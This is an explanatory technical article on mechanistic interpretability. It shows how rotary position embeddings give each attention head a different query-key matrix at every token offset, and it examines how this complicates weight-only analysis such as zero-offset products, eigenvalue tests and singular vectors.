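# Reading the query-key weights of attention heads that use rotary position embeddings

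## Attention heads, their weight matrices and rotary position embeddings

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Most of the computation in a layer processes each position separately, but attention moves information between positions. Each layer splits this work among several attention heads that run in parallel.

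Each attention head has a few weight matrices, which stay fixed after training. They are an obvious target for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. If the matrices alone showed which tokens a head attends to, a researcher could describe the head once for all inputs, without running the model on sample text that might not be representative. In the small transformers that researchers analyzed in 2021, one matrix per head showed much of this. Most language models since then use rotary position embeddings, which rotate a head's query and key vectors by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, so the head has a different matrix for every distance between tokens.

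### From the residual stream to an attention score

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer maintains at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which each layer reads from through a linear projection and writes to by adding its output. The stream has d_model dimensions, from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A single head works in a much smaller space of d_head dimensions, often 64 or 128.

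Suppose a head is collecting information for position m, and consider some position n at or before it. Write x_m and x_n for the residual-stream vectors at the two places. The head has three matrices that map the stream down to d_head dimensions, and they produce

query: q_m = W_Q x_m

key: k_n = W_K x_n

value: v_n = W_V x_n

The attention score of a query q_m and a key k_n is their dot product divided by √d_head. The division only rescales the scores, and most formulas in this area drop it. The softmax function then converts all the scores of one query into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two scores therefore determines the ratio of their weights, so a token whose score is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times as much attention. Adding the same constant to every score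 of a query leaves the weights unchanged, which is one reason why a raw score means little unless it is compared with the query's other scores.

The head then multiplies each value by its attention weight and sums the results. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this sum back to d_model dimensions, and the head adds the output to the residual stream at position m.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Now write the score out in terms of the residual stream, for a head without any rotation:

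q_m · k_n = (W_Q x_m)ᵀ(W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_n

Without rotary position embeddings, W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through their product, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. The score is a bilinear form, meaning a function of two vectors that is linear in each, and W_QK is its matrix. Training determines the product but leaves the two factors partly arbitrary. For any invertible d_head by d_head matrix A, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K changes the head's queries and keys but leaves every score the same. The individual entries of a query therefore have no fixed meaning. In a model with 768 stream dimensions and 64-dimensional heads, W_QK is a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64.

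W_V and W_O combine in the same way into W_OV = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of a head the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. Their argument for studying the halves separately is a thought experiment. Run the model once and record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. (Biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, complicate this a little. Both fold into the weights, apart from one scale factor per position.)

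In a one-layer model, the stream at the head's input is the token embedding, so multiplying W_QK on both sides by the embedding matrix W_E gives a table, W_EᵀW_QKW_E, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the attention score between one token as query and another as key. The corresponding OV table, W_UW_OVW_E, where W_U is the matrix that turns the stream into next-token scores (logits), lists how attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Together, the tables give rules such as "keep … in → mind": at the token "in", the head attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind".

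The tables also explained some of the model's mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit has no access to the attending token. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors by reading the weights, which is a strong argument for weight-only analysis.

The trouble is size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes a table of 2.5 billion entries, and so the 2021 paper relied on summary statistics:

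- **Eigenvalues of the OV table.** An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, so a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is probably copying. By this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy.
- **Eigenvalues on the QK side.** The same statistic tests for matching, that is, whether tokens tend to give high scores to themselves.
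- **Composition scores.** For an earlier head h₁ and a later head h₂, the size of W_QK(h₂)W_OV(h₁), relative to the sizes of its two factors, indicates how much the later head's keys draw on what the earlier head wrote.

Elhage and colleagues present the eigenvalue test as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. A software bug caused errors in their original diagram of composition scores, and the corrected diagram shows more composition between heads than the paper had described. The two statistics on the QK side also require a head to have a single W_QK.

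Another way to summarise W_QK is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. The u's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v's, and the singular values σ are non-negative and ordered from largest to smallest. For W_QK, this splits the score into terms σᵢ(uᵢ·x_m)(vᵢ·x_n), each pairing one query-side direction with one key-side direction. At most d_head of the terms are nonzero, and if a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a few pairs of directions account for most of what the head matches.

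### Where position enters in the 2021 models

The score x_mᵀW_QKx_n depends on the positions m and n only through the two vectors. Shuffling the earlier tokens therefore doesn't change the score each one gets from a given query, so a transformer needs another source of information about word order. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out of the main equations of their 2021 paper because there were several competing methods, and any of them would have complicated the algebra.

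Their models did have a position mechanism, though. It adds a vector p_m, built from sines and cosines of the position, to a copy of the stream immediately before the multiplication by W_Q and W_K. Position thus reaches the queries and keys but never the values or the stream itself. The score becomes

(x_m + p_m)ᵀW_QK(x_n + p_n) = x_mᵀW_QKx_n + x_mᵀW_QKp_n + p_mᵀW_QKx_n + p_mᵀW_QKp_n

All four terms use the same W_QK. The token-token term is the same at every distance, but the last term can encode a preference for a certain distance. Shifting a sinusoidal vector by a fixed number of positions multiplies it by a rotation matrix, and W_QK can contain that rotation in the dimensions that p occupies.

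Elhage and colleagues chose this mechanism deliberately. They explain in their technical details that it keeps position out of the residual stream, where later layers could do arithmetic on it, "without the distorted QK matrices like rotary". Rotary embeddings would have kept position out of the stream just as well. The best-known demonstration of reading heads from W_QK therefore comes from models whose designers had avoided rotary embeddings, which later became standard.

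### Previous-token heads and induction heads

This literature often discusses two types of head. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, largely regardless of what the tokens are. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B].

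A previous-token head and an induction head work together as a circuit. When B first appears after A, the previous-token head, in an early layer, copies information about A into the residual stream at B's position. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its key at that position partly from this information. When A appears again, its query matches the key at B, so the induction head attends to B. The head's OV circuit then raises B's logit. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls these two steps prefix matching and copying. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the key must contain information written by a head in an earlier layer.

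The induction head was a prime example for weight-only analysis because the theory predicts a matching matrix on the QK side and a copying matrix on the OV side. In the two-layer model Elhage and colleagues examined, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head.

Weight analysis did not scale easily to larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, many of which had MLP layers, nonlinear layers that process each position separately and that the earlier models lacked. They judged the analysis of weights and eigenvalues to be much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, and instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Reading weights was therefore already difficult for reasons unrelated to rotation.

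Rotary models also have both types of head. For instance, *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports previous-token scores of 0.99 and 0.96 for two heads of one such model.

### Rotary position embeddings

In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) required the dot product of a query and a key to depend only on the two token vectors and the relative position of the tokens. Rotation meets this requirement because turning two vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product.

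The method groups the d dimensions of a head into d/2 pairs, numbered from j = 0, and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position m it turns pair j by the angle mθ_j, position times rate, where the rates are

θ_j = base^(−2j/d)

and the base is 10,000 in the original version. If a pair of entries is (a, b) before the rotation, afterwards it is

(a cos mθ_j − b sin mθ_j, a sin mθ_j + b cos mθ_j)

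The model rotates the query W_Qx_m and the key W_Kx_n in every layer that uses the method, and usually leaves the values unrotated. The designer fixes the rotation rates in advance, and rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Rotary embedding multiplies the query and key by rotation matrices, whereas the 2021 models add sinusoidal vectors to the stream vector.

The offset τ is the query's position minus the key's, and it is zero or positive in a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For a fixed pair of pre-rotation vectors, the score depends on position only through τ. In Understanding Data's interactive demonstration, *Rotary position embeddings*, a query at position 64 and a key at position 40 have a score of −3.4649. Moving both 37 positions later does not change the score, because τ is still 24.

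The pairs turn at very different speeds. Pair j completes a full turn every 2π·base^(2j/d) tokens. In a 128-dimensional head with base 10,000, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and completes a turn in about 6.28 tokens. Pair 32 takes 628 tokens, and the slowest, pair 63, takes about 54,400, which is much longer than the texts early rotary models were trained on. Llama 2 has heads of this size and was trained with a context of 4,096 tokens. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey, reports that 36 of the 128 dimensions, or 18 pairs, never completed a turn in training. The slowest pair turned only about 27 degrees.

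Su and colleagues also cited the decay of scores with distance as an advantage of these rates. However, they showed only that an upper bound on the size of the score shrinks as tokens move apart. Li points out that the individual terms are sines and cosines of the offset, which oscillate, so a distant key may well score higher than a near one for a particular query.

Rotary embeddings first appeared in a series of Chinese blog posts by Jianlin Su. In 2021 Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI, an open research group, presented the method to a wider audience in a post called *Rotary Embeddings*, along with their own tests. In models of roughly 1.4 billion parameters, rotary embeddings reached a validation loss of 2.173 (lower is better), compared with 2.240 for learned position vectors and 2.223 for the relative scheme of Google's T5 model. EleutherAI added the method to its training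 code, and PaLM and LLaMA later adopted it.

By 2026 rotary position embeddings (RoPE) are the usual choice among open-weight language models, although fewer models use the original form. Even *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes RoPE as widely used. Li's list of models, current to August 2026, gives a base of 500,000 for Llama 3 and one million for Qwen3. Llama 3's base lengthens the longest period of a 128-dimensional head to about 2.6 million tokens. GLM-5 rotates only 64 of the 256 dimensions in which its heads compare queries with keys, and Kimi K3 rotates none.

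Other models apply rotary embeddings differently from layer to layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares 22 open-weight models, including some with rotary embeddings in every attention layer and hybrids such as Gemma 3, which changes the base between layers, and SmolLM3, which omits the rotation in some layers. Some designs mix a few layers of full-range attention with local or linear layers that need less compute. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the full-range layers in these designs have gone from full rotation to partial rotation and, most recently, to none. A Nous Research fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B, listed in the *LLM Architecture Gallery* in November 2026, is at the partial-rotation stage, with 16 attention layers out of 64. It is hard to say much about closed models. For example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 does not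 disclose how the model encodes position.

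## Why a rotary head has a different query-key matrix at every offset

In a head without rotary embeddings, the score for two residual-stream vectors is x_mᵀW_QKx_n, regardless of their tokens' positions. In a rotary head, the score also includes a rotation between W_Q and W_K, and the angle of that rotation depends on the offset between the tokens.

### The rotation between the two weight matrices

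Let d be the head dimension, and let R_m be the d by d matrix that applies the rotations for position m. It consists of d/2 small rotation matrices along the diagonal, one for each pair of dimensions, or frequency block. The head turns the query into R_mW_Qx_m and the key into R_nW_Kx_n, so the score (leaving out the division by √d) is

(R_mW_Qx_m)ᵀ(R_nW_Kx_n) = x_mᵀW_Qᵀ R_mᵀR_n W_Kx_n

The transpose of a rotation undoes it. R_mᵀR_n therefore turns each block forward by n steps and back by m steps, which amounts to turning it back by τ = m − n steps, or R_τᵀ. This gives

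score = x_mᵀM_τx_n, where M_τ = W_QᵀR_τᵀW_K

The absolute positions cancel, as Su and colleagues intended, but the offset remains. Instead of one W_QK, a rotary head has an offset family of matrices, M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on, one for each offset. Notation varies between papers. *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* (Wendler, 2025) puts R_{n−m} in the middle, which equals R_τᵀ. Other papers put the key first, which transposes each matrix in the family.

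O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, compares position schemes by sorting the terms of the attention score according to whether they involve both token vectors (the bilinear part), only one, or neither. In the 2021 models, position enters only the terms with one token vector or none. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, puts position only in the term with no token vector. Rotary attention has only the bilinear part, so all its position information is in the matrix that researchers try to read in weight-only analysis.

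The query-key matrix M_τ is different at every offset τ, provided that W_Q and W_K have full rank. The fastest block of R_τ usually turns one radian per token, and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns, so R_τ never repeats. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports the full-rank assumption for the models it studies, where both matrices are well-conditioned (far from losing rank). A Llama 2 head therefore has 4,096 different query-key matrices over its training context.

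However, the outer factors of M_τ, W_Qᵀ on the left and W_K on the right, are the same at every offset. The head therefore always reads its queries from one fixed d-dimensional subspace of the stream and its keys from another. The offset changes only how the head pairs directions in one subspace with directions in the other.

### Cosine parts and sine parts

In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle φ is cos φ · I + sin φ · J, where I is the identity and J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] is a quarter turn (the inner brackets are the rows). Its transpose is cos φ · I − sin φ · J. Let W_{Q,j} and W_{K,j} be the two rows of W_Q and of W_K that produce block j. Since the rotation never mixes blocks, the family splits into a sum over them:

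M_τ = Σ_j [cos(τθ_j) S_j − sin(τθ_j) T_j]

S_j = W_{Q,j}ᵀW_{K,j}

T_j = W_{Q,j}ᵀJW_{K,j}

The cosine part S_j and the sine part T_j are fixed matrices. The offset only changes the numbers in front of them.

For a pre-rotation query pair (q₁, q₂) and key pair (k₁, k₂), the cosine part gives the ordinary dot product, q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. The sine part gives q₂k₁ − q₁k₂, which is zero when the two pairs lie along one line and largest in magnitude when they are perpendicular. Together, the two parts form the wave |q||k| cos(τθ_j + φ_j), which is block j's contribution to the score. Here φ_j is the angle from the key pair to the query pair before any rotation. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) uses this form to plot how each block of a head's average query and key contributes to the score as distance grows.

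Complex numbers make the formula shorter. Treat each pair as one number, q = q₁ + iq₂. Turning the pair then means multiplying it by e^{imθ_j}, which is how Jianlin Su writes the method in the blog post translated as *Transformer Upgrade Path*. The dot product of two pairs is the real part of the first number times the complex conjugate of the second, so the rotated pairs contribute Re(q k̄ e^{iτθ_j}), where k̄ is the conjugate of k. In terms of the weights,

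M_τ = Re Σ_j e^{iτθ_j}(S_j + iT_j)

The cosine and sine parts of each block are thus the real and imaginary parts of a single complex matrix. This matrix has rank one because it is the outer product of one complex vector from W_Q and one from W_K.

Computing these parts from a downloaded model requires pairing the right rows. According to Jonasson, the Transformers library typically pairs dimension i with dimension i + r/2, where r is the number of rotated dimensions, whereas DeepSeek-V2-Lite pairs adjacent dimensions. Pairing the wrong rows gives wrong cosine and sine parts. The mistake is easy to miss because the cosine parts still add up to W_QᵀW_K, which is a sum over all the rows however they are paired.

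### At most d fixed matrices

Each of the d/2 blocks has two parts, so d fixed matrices are enough to describe the head at every offset. In a Llama 2 head, each of the 4,096 matrices is a weighted sum of the same 128 fixed matrices. If a model leaves some head dimensions unrotated, those dimensions together add one constant matrix and have no sine part.

The first d matrices in the family also determine all the others. When the rates are distinct, M_0 to M_{d−1} provide enough linear equations to solve for every S_j and T_j. Multiplying out the weights is a much easier and more accurate way to compute them. In a 128-dimensional head with base 10,000, the slowest block turns less than one degree over the first 128 offsets, so rounding errors would swamp the resulting change in the matrices.

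O'Desky's parameter counts indicate how constrained the family is. Attention that could use any bilinear form at each distance would need ℓN² parameters for its scores, where N is the dimension of the stream and ℓ is the sequence length. Rotary attention needs 2N², the same as ordinary attention.

The family has this structure because offsets add up. A turn for τ steps followed by a turn for one more is a turn for τ + 1 steps, so R_τ is the τ-th power of R_1. *Algebraic Positional Encodings* (Kogkalidis, Bernardy and Garg, 2023) represents offsets more generally, by the powers of any orthogonal matrix, that is, any matrix that preserves lengths. Such a matrix equals PQPᵀ, where Q consists of two-dimensional rotations (reflections aside) and P is a change of basis. Its τ-th power is PQ^τPᵀ, and W_Q and W_K can absorb P during training. Rotary embedding therefore restricts the model because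 the designer fixes the rates of rotation, not because the designer fixes which dimensions turn together.

At offset zero every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so the zero-offset product is

M_0 = Σ_j S_j = W_QᵀW_K

Applying the 2021 recipe unchanged to a rotary model gives this matrix. It contains the sum of the cosine parts, from which the individual terms cannot be recovered, and none of the sine parts.

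The model uses M_0 only when a token attends to itself. The two vectors in the bilinear form are then equal, so only the symmetric part of M_0, (M_0 + M_0ᵀ)/2, affects the score, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*.

M_0 can also serve as a reference point, as in Bento's *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), which splits each M_τ into a content term, M_0, and a positional perturbation, M_τ − M_0. The split is exact, but the names are a little misleading. After half a turn, a block contributes −S_j to the score, so its "perturbation" is twice the size of its content term and has the opposite sign. Any other member of the family could also be the reference.

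### Two heads with the same zero-offset product

A small example shows how much M_0 can leave out. The stream and two heads each have two dimensions, and the single rotary block makes a quarter turn per token. The first head has W_Q = W_K = I, and the second has W_Q = G and W_K = G⁻¹, where G = diag(2, 1/2).

| Offset | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
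| 1 | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | [[0, 4], [−1/4, 0]] |
| 2 | [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] | [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] |
| 3 | [[0, −1], [1, 0]] | [[0, −4], [1/4, 0]] |

Both heads have the identity as their zero-offset product, and they agree again after half a turn, but they differ at offset 1. When a token with the vector (1, 0) attends to the previous token, with the vector (0, 1), the score is 1 in the first head and 4 in the second. Compared with a token that scores 0, the previous token gets about 2.7 times as much attention in the first head and about 55 times as much in the second. The cosine part is the identity in both heads, so they differ only in the sine part, which is J in the first head and [[0, −4], [1/4, 0]] in the second.

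The summary statistics from 2021 can also mislead in this example. Both singular values of M_0 are 1, which suggests a head that treats all directions equally. The first head does so at every offset, but the second head has singular values of 4 and 1/4 at offset 1. The eigenvalue test for matching does worse, because it is misleading for both heads. At offset 0 both eigenvalues are +1, which suggests that the heads are perfect matchers, but at offset 2 both are −1, and each head gives a negative score to a vector paired with a copy of itself. Eigenvalues also cannot distinguish the two heads at any offset, because the second head's matrix is always GM_τG⁻¹, where M_τ is the first head's matrix, and this operation preserves eigenvalues.

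A real head has dozens of blocks that rotate at different rates, so they don't all reverse together. Wendler works out the identity case for a full set of rates. If every position holds the same vector, the score at offset τ is the sum over blocks of cos(τθ_j) times the squared length of the vector's part in block j. The score is highest at offset zero. As the offset grows, the fast blocks reverse first, while the slowest hardly rotate.

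### Which changes of basis leave a rotary head unchanged

In a model without rotary embeddings, the two heads in the example would be the same head, because the second is the first after a change of basis, with AW_Q in place of W_Q, (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K in place of W_K, and A = G. In a rotary model such a change has to leave every M_τ as it was:

W_QᵀAᵀ R_τᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀR_τᵀW_K for every τ

If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the equation holds only if AᵀR_τᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ = R_τᵀ, or equivalently AR_τ = R_τA. At τ = 0 the rotation is the identity, so any invertible A satisfies this condition and the two heads have the same M_0. At other offsets, A must commute with the rotation.

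Few matrices commute with R_1. When the rates are distinct, R_1 has d distinct complex eigenvalues, e^{iθ_j} and e^{−iθ_j} for each block j, and any matrix that commutes with it must map each of its eigenvectors to a multiple of itself. (*Power law graph attention* (2026) describes this fact as classical linear algebra.) So A can't mix blocks, and within a block it must have the form aI + bJ, which is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. G doesn't have this form because it stretches one dimension of the block and shrinks the other. Doubling both dimensions of the query and halving both dimensions of the key would meet the condition.

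One can rotate a block's query pair and key pair by the same angle, and multiply one pair by a positive number while dividing the other by it. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) notes that one can apply this rotation directly to the query and key weights before the model runs.

That leaves two free numbers per block, or d for the head, compared with d² without rotation. For a 128-dimensional head, this is 128 instead of 16,384. Morrow (2026) gives a short proof of this count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* and extends it to models in which several query heads share one key head and so must share its change of basis. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key heads in each layer. Without rotation or sharing, a layer of that size would have 1,048,576 redundant degrees of freedom in its queries and keys. Sharing reduces this to 131,072, and by Morrow's formula, rotation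 reduces it to 1,024.

The set of allowed changes is larger when rates repeat or some dimensions are unrotated. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that blocks with the same rate can also mix with one another. Unrotated dimensions can mix freely among themselves, as they do in an ordinary head.

Tran and colleagues prove that two rotary attention layers that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads, in scaled rotations within the frequency blocks, and in an arbitrary change of basis on the value-output side of each head. This holds when the layers' matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer have the same offset family.

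Training leaves this remaining freedom open. Tran and colleagues took small trained models, retrained the first attention layer several times from fresh random weights, and measured how much the loss rose along the straight line between two of the resulting sets of weights. For rotary models, matching the heads but ignoring the changes of basis inside them left 62 to 89 percent of the rise. Also aligning the bases inside the heads, on both the query-key and value-output sides, reduced the rise to roughly a tenth of its original size.

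*GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for changes of basis that spread out unusually large values, making a model easier to store at low precision. It uses the full set of rotations between values and outputs but doesn't try to change the basis between queries and keys, because the one free angle per block is too little for this purpose.

The smaller set of allowed changes partly helps interpretability. The dimensions of an ordinary head have no fixed meaning, but in a rotary head with distinct rates, the allowed changes keep each block j in place and leave S_j and T_j unchanged. However, the length of a key depends on the arbitrary scaling, and Yao and colleagues show that the cosine similarity between two keys does too. KeyDiff, which uses this similarity to decide which stored keys to discard, can therefore discard different keys in two models that compute the same function.

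Rotation also changes the effect of key biases, the constant vectors that many models add to their keys. In ordinary attention, as Morrow shows, a key bias has no effect because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which cancels in the softmax. A rotary head rotates the bias along with the rest of the key, so the amount it adds varies with the offset and doesn't cancel. A weight-only analysis of a model with key biases, such as Phi-1, has to include them.

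### A preference that changes with distance

When a head has several rotation rates, the key that best matches a query can depend on the distance between them. For example, suppose a four-dimensional head has θ = 1 in the fast block and θ = 0.01 in the slow one, and W_Q and W_K are again the identity. The query is (1, 0 | 1, 0), with a bar between the blocks. Key A is (2, 0 | 0, 0), which lies entirely in the fast block. Key B is (0, 0 | 1, 0), which matches the query in the slow block, and key C is (0, 0 | −1, 0), the negative of key B. Their scores are 2cos τ, cos(0.01τ) and −cos(0.01τ).

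| Offset | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 300 | −0.04 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

Each key scores highest at one of the offsets. Key C scores lowest under M_0 but highest at offset 300. The fast block can also change the order when the offset shifts by only one. At offset 301, key A again scores highest, with 1.66.

All three keys lie along the query's axis in each block, so the sine parts add nothing to their scores. The score of a key such as (0, 0 | 0, 1) comes entirely from the sine parts. It is 0 at offset zero and rises to 1.00 at offset 157, where the slow block has made a quarter turn.

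A head that adds a distance penalty to a fixed W_QK can't change which of two keys it prefers as their offset changes, because keys at the same offset receive the same penalty. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as adding position to the score versus multiplying the content terms by it, and tests whether the difference matters.

They trained six-layer transformers to find two special words in a random sequence and classify the distance between them, which requires combining a token's identity with its position. The rotary model learned fastest and had the best test accuracy. ALiBi did poorly, and the models with a learned distance bias or no position scheme failed entirely. On a second task, counting special words wherever they occurred, the rotary model nearly matched the models with no positional bias. These are small models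 on artificial tasks, but the results fit the algebra. A rotary head can make the score of a match depend on its distance, and models learn to use this when the task requires it.

### No single matrix, though the weights still determine every score

A rotary head therefore has no single matrix that describes what it matches, so a statistic designed for W_QK, such as its singular values or its composition score with an earlier head, can be computed only at a chosen offset. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* notes that, as a result, the predecessor of its circuit-tracing method had to use position-specific matrices for rotary models.

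W_Q, W_K (with any biases) and the list of rates still determine M_τ at every offset, including offsets that no sample text contains. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could give each pair of tokens a single attention score. With rotary embeddings, the score for "in" attending to "keep" would be a curve over distance, and in a 128-dimensional head the weights would specify it exactly with 64 amplitudes and 64 phases. A curve is harder to take in than a single score, but even the full table of single scores was too large to read.

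*RoVE* (2026) observes that rotary embedding makes the QK circuit, but not the OV circuit, depend on relative position. W_OV is therefore still one matrix, and the copying test still applies. The OV circuit does vary with the offset in models that rotate the values too. *RoVE* proposes this, and DeepSeek-V4 does it in effect, since it stores keys and values together and has to rotate its output back.

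How well a single matrix describes a head depends on which blocks contain the head's large weights. In a 128-dimensional head with base 10,000, the slowest block turns less than seven degrees over 1,000 tokens. Its cosine is still above 0.99 and its sine below 0.12, so if a head matched queries to keys only in that block, M_0 would describe it well over most of a short text. In the fastest block, the cosine is already negative at an offset of two tokens. Averaging M_τ over many offsets would nearly remove such a block, even if the head relies on it.

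## Using one matrix anyway: the zero-offset product and the average over offsets

To use singular values, eigenvalue tests or composition scores on a rotary head, a researcher must either pick one matrix from the offset family or combine several. The zero-offset product, M_0 = W_QᵀW_K, is the easiest to pick because it requires no decision about distance. A plain average of M_τ over a range of offsets is the easiest way to combine several.

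### Published work that uses the zero-offset product

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, computed W_QᵀW_K for many open models and measured how symmetric it is. The matrices were more symmetric in encoder-only models, which learn to fill in missing tokens from both sides, than in decoder-only models, which predict the next token. The decoder-only matrices had more columns with unusually large norms. The models include LLaMA 3, Mistral and ModernBERT, which all use rotary embeddings, but the paper's formula for the attention score leaves out the rotation.

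Rotation does not preserve symmetry. In the first two-dimensional head of the earlier example (W_Q = W_K = I, a quarter turn per token), the matrix is symmetric at offset 0 and antisymmetric at offset 1, so a symmetry score would drop from its maximum to its minimum within one token. It is also odd to measure the antisymmetric part of M_0 in a rotary head, because M_0 applies only when a token attends to itself, and the antisymmetric part has no effect in that case.

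The contrast between encoders and decoders may well be real anyway, because Saponati and colleagues also found it in model families without rotary embeddings, such as BERT. The result about columns is probably more reliable. Each column of M_τ is W_QᵀR_τᵀ times the corresponding column of W_K. Rotation does not change the length of the W_K column, so a stream dimension with very large key weights will tend to produce a large column of M_τ at every offset.

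Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, edited M_0 in three rotary image-description models to make them mention fewer objects that are not in the image. In every head of the middle third of the layers, they set the largest one to three singular values of M_0 to zero, then changed W_Q to produce the edited matrix. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a standard measure of invented objects fell from 31.4 to 28.6, while removing randomly chosen singular vectors left it at 31.3. The measure fell much less on the other two models, from 33.8 to 33.2 and from 34.1 to 33.8.

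This experiment supports the claim that the query directions u matter for these errors. It doesn't establish that M_0 describes what rotary heads match, because it doesn't test whether the head pairs u₁ with v₁ at any offset other than zero. Suppose the edit removes the term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ by changing W_Q alone. If W_K has full rank, the only way to do this is to replace W_Q with W_Q(I − u₁u₁ᵀ), which doesn't depend on the key-side direction v₁. The stream direction u₁ then contributes nothing to the edited head's queries at any offset. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their edit does not model rotary embeddings.

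### A toy rotary head with known features

A more direct test needs a model in which the right answer is known. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built one in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. A feature is a direction in the stream that represents a concept. In the basic version, which has no rotation, the network has 20 features and a ten-dimensional stream. A token is a sum of randomly chosen features, each with a random strength. The network learns the feature directions and the head's weights together. It is trained to recover which features went into a token and to make its single head reproduce a prescribed attention pattern, such as attending strongly when the query token contains feature 0 and the key token contains feature 1.

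After training, the singular vectors of W_QᵀW_K pointed along the features that the head had to match. When there is only one pair to match, the matrix should give that pair a high score and every other combination a low one. Franco and colleagues prove that if the features are spread evenly over the space, the best matrix is a multiple of the outer product of the pair's two features, so its only singular vectors are those features. This doesn't fully explain the result for several pairs, because singular vectors are perpendicular to each other and features need not be. However, the pressure to reconstruct tokens also pushes the important features towards right angles, so that they interfere less.

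In an appendix they add rotary embeddings, with 16 positions and a base of 100. The head has ten dimensions and so five frequency blocks:

| Block | Radians per token | Tokens per turn | Cosine at offset 5 | Cosine at offset 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 6.3 | 0.28 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 15.8 | −0.41 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 39.6 | 0.70 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 99.6 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 250 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

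The head had to match four pairs of features. For three pairs, the target score was the same at every distance (24, 18 and 15 at full feature strength). For the fourth, it varied with distance as 21 · cos(0.398τ), exactly the rotation rate of block 1. The model computed attention with the rotation in place, but Franco and colleagues took the singular vectors of M_0 alone. These vectors aligned strongly with the features of the three position-independent pairs and also aligned with those of the positional pair.

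They also measured how strongly W_Q and W_K project each feature into each block. The position-independent features were in the slow blocks, 2 to 4, and the positional pair was in block 1. A match stored in block j contributes a wave with that block's rate. Only block 1 can reproduce a target that oscillates at 0.398 radians per token, so training pushes the positional pair there. No block has a rate of zero, so no single block can represent the other pairs exactly, but the error is small if the block turns slowly. Two positions drawn at random from 16 are about five apart on average, and at that distance block 4's cosine has fallen by only 1 percent and block 3's by only 5 percent. Block 2's cosine has reversed sign at the longest distance, but only 2 of the 256 combinations of positions are 15 apart, so this adds little error.

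This sorting explains much of why M_0 works. If the head's position-independent matches are in blocks that barely rotate, M_0 is close to the matrix the head uses at every offset in the toy model's short context.

The positional pair is a less convincing success because its target is a cosine that peaks at offset zero, so M_0 contains the pair at full strength. If the target had peaked at an offset of four tokens, about a quarter turn of block 1, the pair would have had roughly 2 percent of its full strength in M_0, with the opposite sign. The head would still have matched the pair just as well, through the sine part, but the pair's singular vectors would have been almost undetectable in M_0. The toy happens to use a favourable phase, since a previous-token head, for example, peaks at offset 1.

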